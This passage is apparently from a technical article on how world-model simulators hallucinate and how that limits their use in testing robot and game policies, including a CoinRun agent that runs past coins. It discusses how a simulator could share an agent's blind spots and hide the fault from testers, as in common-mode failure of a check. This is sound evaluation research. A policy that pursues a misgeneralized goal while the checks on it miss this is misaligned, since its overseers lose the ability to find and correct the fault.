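The models in the last row received exact positions and angles instead of images. They trained on the same one-sided recordings but almost never failed at Avoid-T. So the recordings allowed a model to ignore the action but didn't force it to, and much of the image models' failure must come from how they process images. An image can be unfamiliar even when the agent and the block are each in a familiar position.

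Stack-T was harder even for models given the true state. When the agent moves freely, its next position depends mainly on its current position and the direction it moves. The result of a push depends jointly on the agent's position, the block's angle and the direction of the push, so a model can't learn the effect of each separately and then combine them.

Average prediction error was a poor indicator of failure on Avoid-T. LeWorldModel's one-step error was 1.42 times as high on Avoid-T as on Push-T, and the Sensorimotor World Model's was 1.59 times as high, but of the two, only LeWorldModel's success rate collapsed. DriftWorld's error was lower on Avoid-T than on Push-T, but its success rate fell to zero.

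### Three kinds of hallucination

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studied gaps in coverage on a much larger scale. Its dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and playing arcade games. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, largely following the design of Dreamer 4. An encoder compresses each video frame into a code, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder turns codes back into frames.

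In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder change the picture before the model has predicted anything. Hansen and Wang give the example of a maze that was not in the training data. The decoded picture might have the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data, and the rollout then continues in that wrong maze.

An action-marginalized hallucination is the failure derived above, in which the video looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among recordings and count the action as ignored if the model's error rises by less than 10%.

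A scene-diverging hallucination is an impossible event during the rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. These hallucinations are most frequent in situations that the recordings barely cover.

In CoinRun, a perceptual or scene-diverging hallucination could erase a mid-level coin or move it to the end wall. An action-marginalized hallucination could leave the coin in place but still mislead the tester by showing the character running past it, even when the agent is pursuing the coin.

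### A pot that vanished

Objects that the model has never seen are a harder test than new combinations. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, used a world model to check a robot arm's plans before the arm carried them out. The model had trained on 500 episodes recorded in the arm's toy kitchen, 300 of them of random movement. Objects from outside the training data, such as a cooking pot and a cardboard box, warped or disappeared within a few predicted frames. In one example, the pot vanished from the prediction, and the checker approved a plan that would have hit it.

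The model also made errors with familiar objects. In one rollout, it predicted that the arm would pick up a green pepper when the arm would actually have missed. In another, the pepper disappeared from the model's prediction.

Their remedy uses the distortion to decide which objects to remove. The model first predicts the result of a harmless, familiar movement, and GPT-4o looks for objects that deform in the prediction. An image editor removes those objects from the opening picture, the model predicts again, and a program pastes the objects back into each predicted frame at the right depth. Any plan that moves the arm through a pasted object counts as a collision. The predictions became much more accurate, and the robot's success rate with new objects rose by up to three times.

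The method suits obstacles, which the robot should never touch. In CoinRun, a pasted coin would stay on the screen, but the tester would still need a rule that ends the episode on contact.

### When the blind spots coincide

No one has measured how often a CoinRun agent and its simulator fail in the same places, so this argument is an inference from the experiments above.

Neither the agent nor a simulator trained on the original levels has seen a coin away from the end wall, but their training penalizes different mistakes. The agent isn't penalized for failing to notice the coin, because running to the wall always collects it. A simulator that predicts images makes an error whenever it leaves out a visible coin.

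That penalty is small. If the coin covers 20 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 picture and is visible in one frame out of ten, it accounts for about 0.05% of the pixels the simulator has to predict. A simulator with too little capacity will use it for other parts of the picture, as the small Sokoban model did when it lost the blue tile. *FOCUS* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer model could reconstruct a robot and the background but had trouble with the objects the robot was handling. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that models which reconstruct the whole scene do substantially worse when the relevant objects fill only a small part of it. Still, the penalty encourages a large enough simulator to learn what a coin looks like, while nothing in the agent's training encourages the agent to do so.

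A simulator that can draw a coin beside a wall may not keep one in place elsewhere. It may have learned that objects stay put while the view scrolls, or only that coins belong next to walls. Nam and colleagues find that a model can handle new combinations if each part of the next situation depends on only a few inputs, the recordings cover those inputs, and the model has learned each dependency separately. Even if the simulator draws each picture accurately, recordings from the original CoinRun levels can't ensure this, because they fit both "the episode ends at the wall" and "the episode ends at the coin".

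However, the agent that ignores coins is easy to simulate. It runs right, which the recordings cover thoroughly, and the simulator only has to keep the coin where it is. The agent that pursues coins is harder to simulate because it may climb to a side ledge, which the recorded agent rarely did, and touch a coin there, which the recorded agent never did. A simulator trained on the faulty agent's play may therefore be more accurate for that agent than for a sound one. Its typical mistake would then be a false alarm about a sound agent.

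The table gives the likely results for a coin halfway along the level.

| How the world model trained | Agent that runs past the coin | Agent that goes for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts only reward and value, from the faulty agent's play | Reward at the wall, so the fault is hidden | Probably no reward at the coin, so the agent looks faulty |
| Predicts pictures, from the faulty agent's play | Fault visible if the coin stays in place | The climb may go wrong, so the agent may look faulty |
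| Predicts pictures, from many players on the original levels | Fault visible if the coin stays in place | The climb is probably right, but play may continue after contact |
| Predicts pictures, from levels with coins in varied places | Fault visible | The agent reaches the coin and the episode ends |

The model is most likely to share the agent's blind spots when it uses the agent's encoder or is trained to match the agent's features. Wang and colleagues link this setup to common-mode failure, in which one cause disables both the system and its check.

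The objective that fixed the Sensorimotor World Model's failure on Avoid-T might not help here either. That model also has to infer which action connected two successive situations, which makes it keep track of things that the agent's actions change. A coin on a ledge doesn't move when the character does, so a model could leave the coin out of its representation and still infer every action.

### Recordings from other policies

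The most direct remedy is to record other behaviour. Hansen and Wang tried this on ten tasks their model had not been trained on. They collected 50 episodes per task with each of several methods and trained the model further on each set. One method, driven by curiosity, simulated action sequences in the world model, scored each by how likely the model was to be hallucinating, and carried out the sequence with the highest score in the real environment.

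The table shows, in decibels, how much closer the predicted frames were to the real ones than repeating the last frame would have been. It also gives the score, from 0 to 1, of a planner using the model. Random actions scored 0.118.

| Extra recordings | Gain over repeating the last frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
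| Curiosity-driven | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Adding fifty episodes fixed the model's predicted images almost regardless of who was playing. The planning scores depended much more on how the episodes were played, and adding episodes of random actions or no actions gave lower scores than adding none. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

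Recordings work best when they show different actions from the same starting point. Xu and colleagues, who partly repaired a robot model with altered demonstrations, compared those demonstrations with fresh failures of the robot's own policy, using the same number of failures and the same amount of training. They measured how much higher the model scored successful actions than failing ones. The gap was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one and then departs from it, so the model can't predict the different result without using the action.

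Developers can even improve a model without new recordings. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) shifted the end point of recorded arm movements, had a model generate videos of the altered movements, and trained it to avoid visible errors, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it. People labelled the errors in thousands of generated videos, and a second model learned from those labels to score new ones. In 160 test cases, the share with faulty interactions fell from 48.12% to 6.25%. However, the scoring model can only penalize what looks wrong, and every frame looks fine when a CoinRun simulator wrongly draws the coin at the wall after the ledge has scrolled out of view.

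In CoinRun, recording more varied actions does not make up for missing levels. Recordings of a thousand different players on the original levels would teach the simulator how climbing works, but none would show a player taking a coin from a ledge. That would require levels with moved coins, and a tester who has those can simply run the agent on them. Extra recordings are more valuable for robots. A human operator can steer the arm safely around scissors on a laptop, and developers can then test many versions of a policy in the improved model without risking the laptop each time.

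### Broad pretraining

A simulator trained on millions of other videos might have learned that objects don't vanish. Hansen and Wang's results suggest that broader training helps the encoder and decoder. The encoder and decoder they trained on 200 tasks reconstructed images from those tasks with an accuracy of 38.3 decibels, but only 17.3 on the ten new tasks. Those of Wan 2.1, a general video model, scored about 36.5 on both sets of tasks without further training.

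A model that encodes a new scene correctly can still mispredict what happens in it. DINO-WM uses an image encoder pretrained on a large, general image collection, and only its dynamics network learned from the Push-T recordings. It did worse at Avoid-T than LeWorldModel, which learned everything from those recordings. Chen and colleagues, whose kitchen robot also used DINO-WM, add that models trained on large, varied collections that extend beyond robotics still distort unfamiliar objects.

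Pretrained models differed widely in the human ratings in *MiraBench*. After a change that should have caused failure, raters judged that DreamDojo still showed success in 60% of clips, while a version of Wan 2.1 never did, with about 30 rated clips for each model. DreamDojo had also learned from a large collection of videos of people, so breadth of training data alone can't explain the difference.

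A CoinRun simulator built on a general video model would therefore probably keep the coin on its ledge more reliably. But whether it ends the episode when the agent touches the coin would still depend on the CoinRun recordings.

### Warning signals in the model and in the agent

If a simulator can't be right everywhere, it would help to know where it is wrong. Hansen and Wang propose three signals that require no further training:

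- **Round-trip error.** A program decodes the predicted code ẑ into a picture, encodes that picture again, and measures the difference, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. A picture that the encoder has no good code for comes back changed.
- **Flow instability.** The dynamics network starts from random noise and refines its prediction in several steps. The signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps.
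- **Variance between seeds.** The network predicts the same step several times from different noise, and the signal measures how much the results disagree.

They divide each signal by how much the scene normally moves, because fast scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher signals went with worse predictions.

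They also measured how well the signals separate failures from sound predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signals scored 0.868 to 0.887 for ignored actions, compared with 0.803 for the amount of motion alone. For diverging scenes, the signals scored 0.919 to 0.939, compared with 0.927 for motion alone. So the signals improve on motion alone mainly for ignored actions.

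All three signals could miss a confident blind spot that the simulator shares with the policy. If the simulator moves the coin to the wall every time, its predictions agree with one another, settle quickly and look like ordinary training pictures, so the signals would be low where the simulation hides the fault. This too is inference, since Hansen and Wang did not test a case in which the model and a policy had learned the same wrong association.

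A policy's own uncertainty can also miss its blind spots. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent trained on the original levels hand control to an expert agent whenever it was uncertain which action to take. This raised its reward on levels with moved coins, but the agent rarely asked for help when it came across the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked somewhat better, but not clearly better than asking at random moments, perhaps because the coin fills so few pixels.

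To find out how good such a system could be, they trained a separate network on the changed levels to decide when to call the expert. They tested two versions, and both scored well, but only the one given the game's image detected the coin. It called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when none was. The version given only the agent's internal representation called less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), apparently because it had learned to call near ledges, where coins often lay.

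A warning signal taken from inside a network can react only to what the network represents. A simulator that draws coins could therefore give an earlier warning than the agent itself, if it was trained separately and learned more about coins than where they usually are.

### Searching for the model's own failures

A tester can also search for the simulator's errors before using it to search for the policy's errors. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Where World Models Break*, using starting positions and actions that the real environment allows. Their program, BasinLens, runs the model and the environment from the same start, compares the outcomes, and uses the errors found so far to choose the next start. Sometimes it explores distant possibilities, and sometimes it takes a case where the model erred and changes one feature, such as the agent's position, while keeping the rest.

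BasinLens could try 64 of the 12,016 possible starts in Push-T. It found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. A standard search method did so in 40.6%, and its difference from BasinLens could be due to chance. On fresh random seeds, starts next to the worst ones had about twice the average error of starts next to randomly chosen ones, so the errors were not isolated. In a task with two rooms, moving only the starting point raised the error in the agent's predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels.

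Such a search can show a tester where a clean rollout is uninformative. But like a search for distinguishing levels, it can vary only the factors someone has listed. It also needs the real environment for comparison. The Push-T search used eight random seeds for each of 64 starts, or 512 runs. At two minutes a run, that would take about 17 hours on a physical robot.
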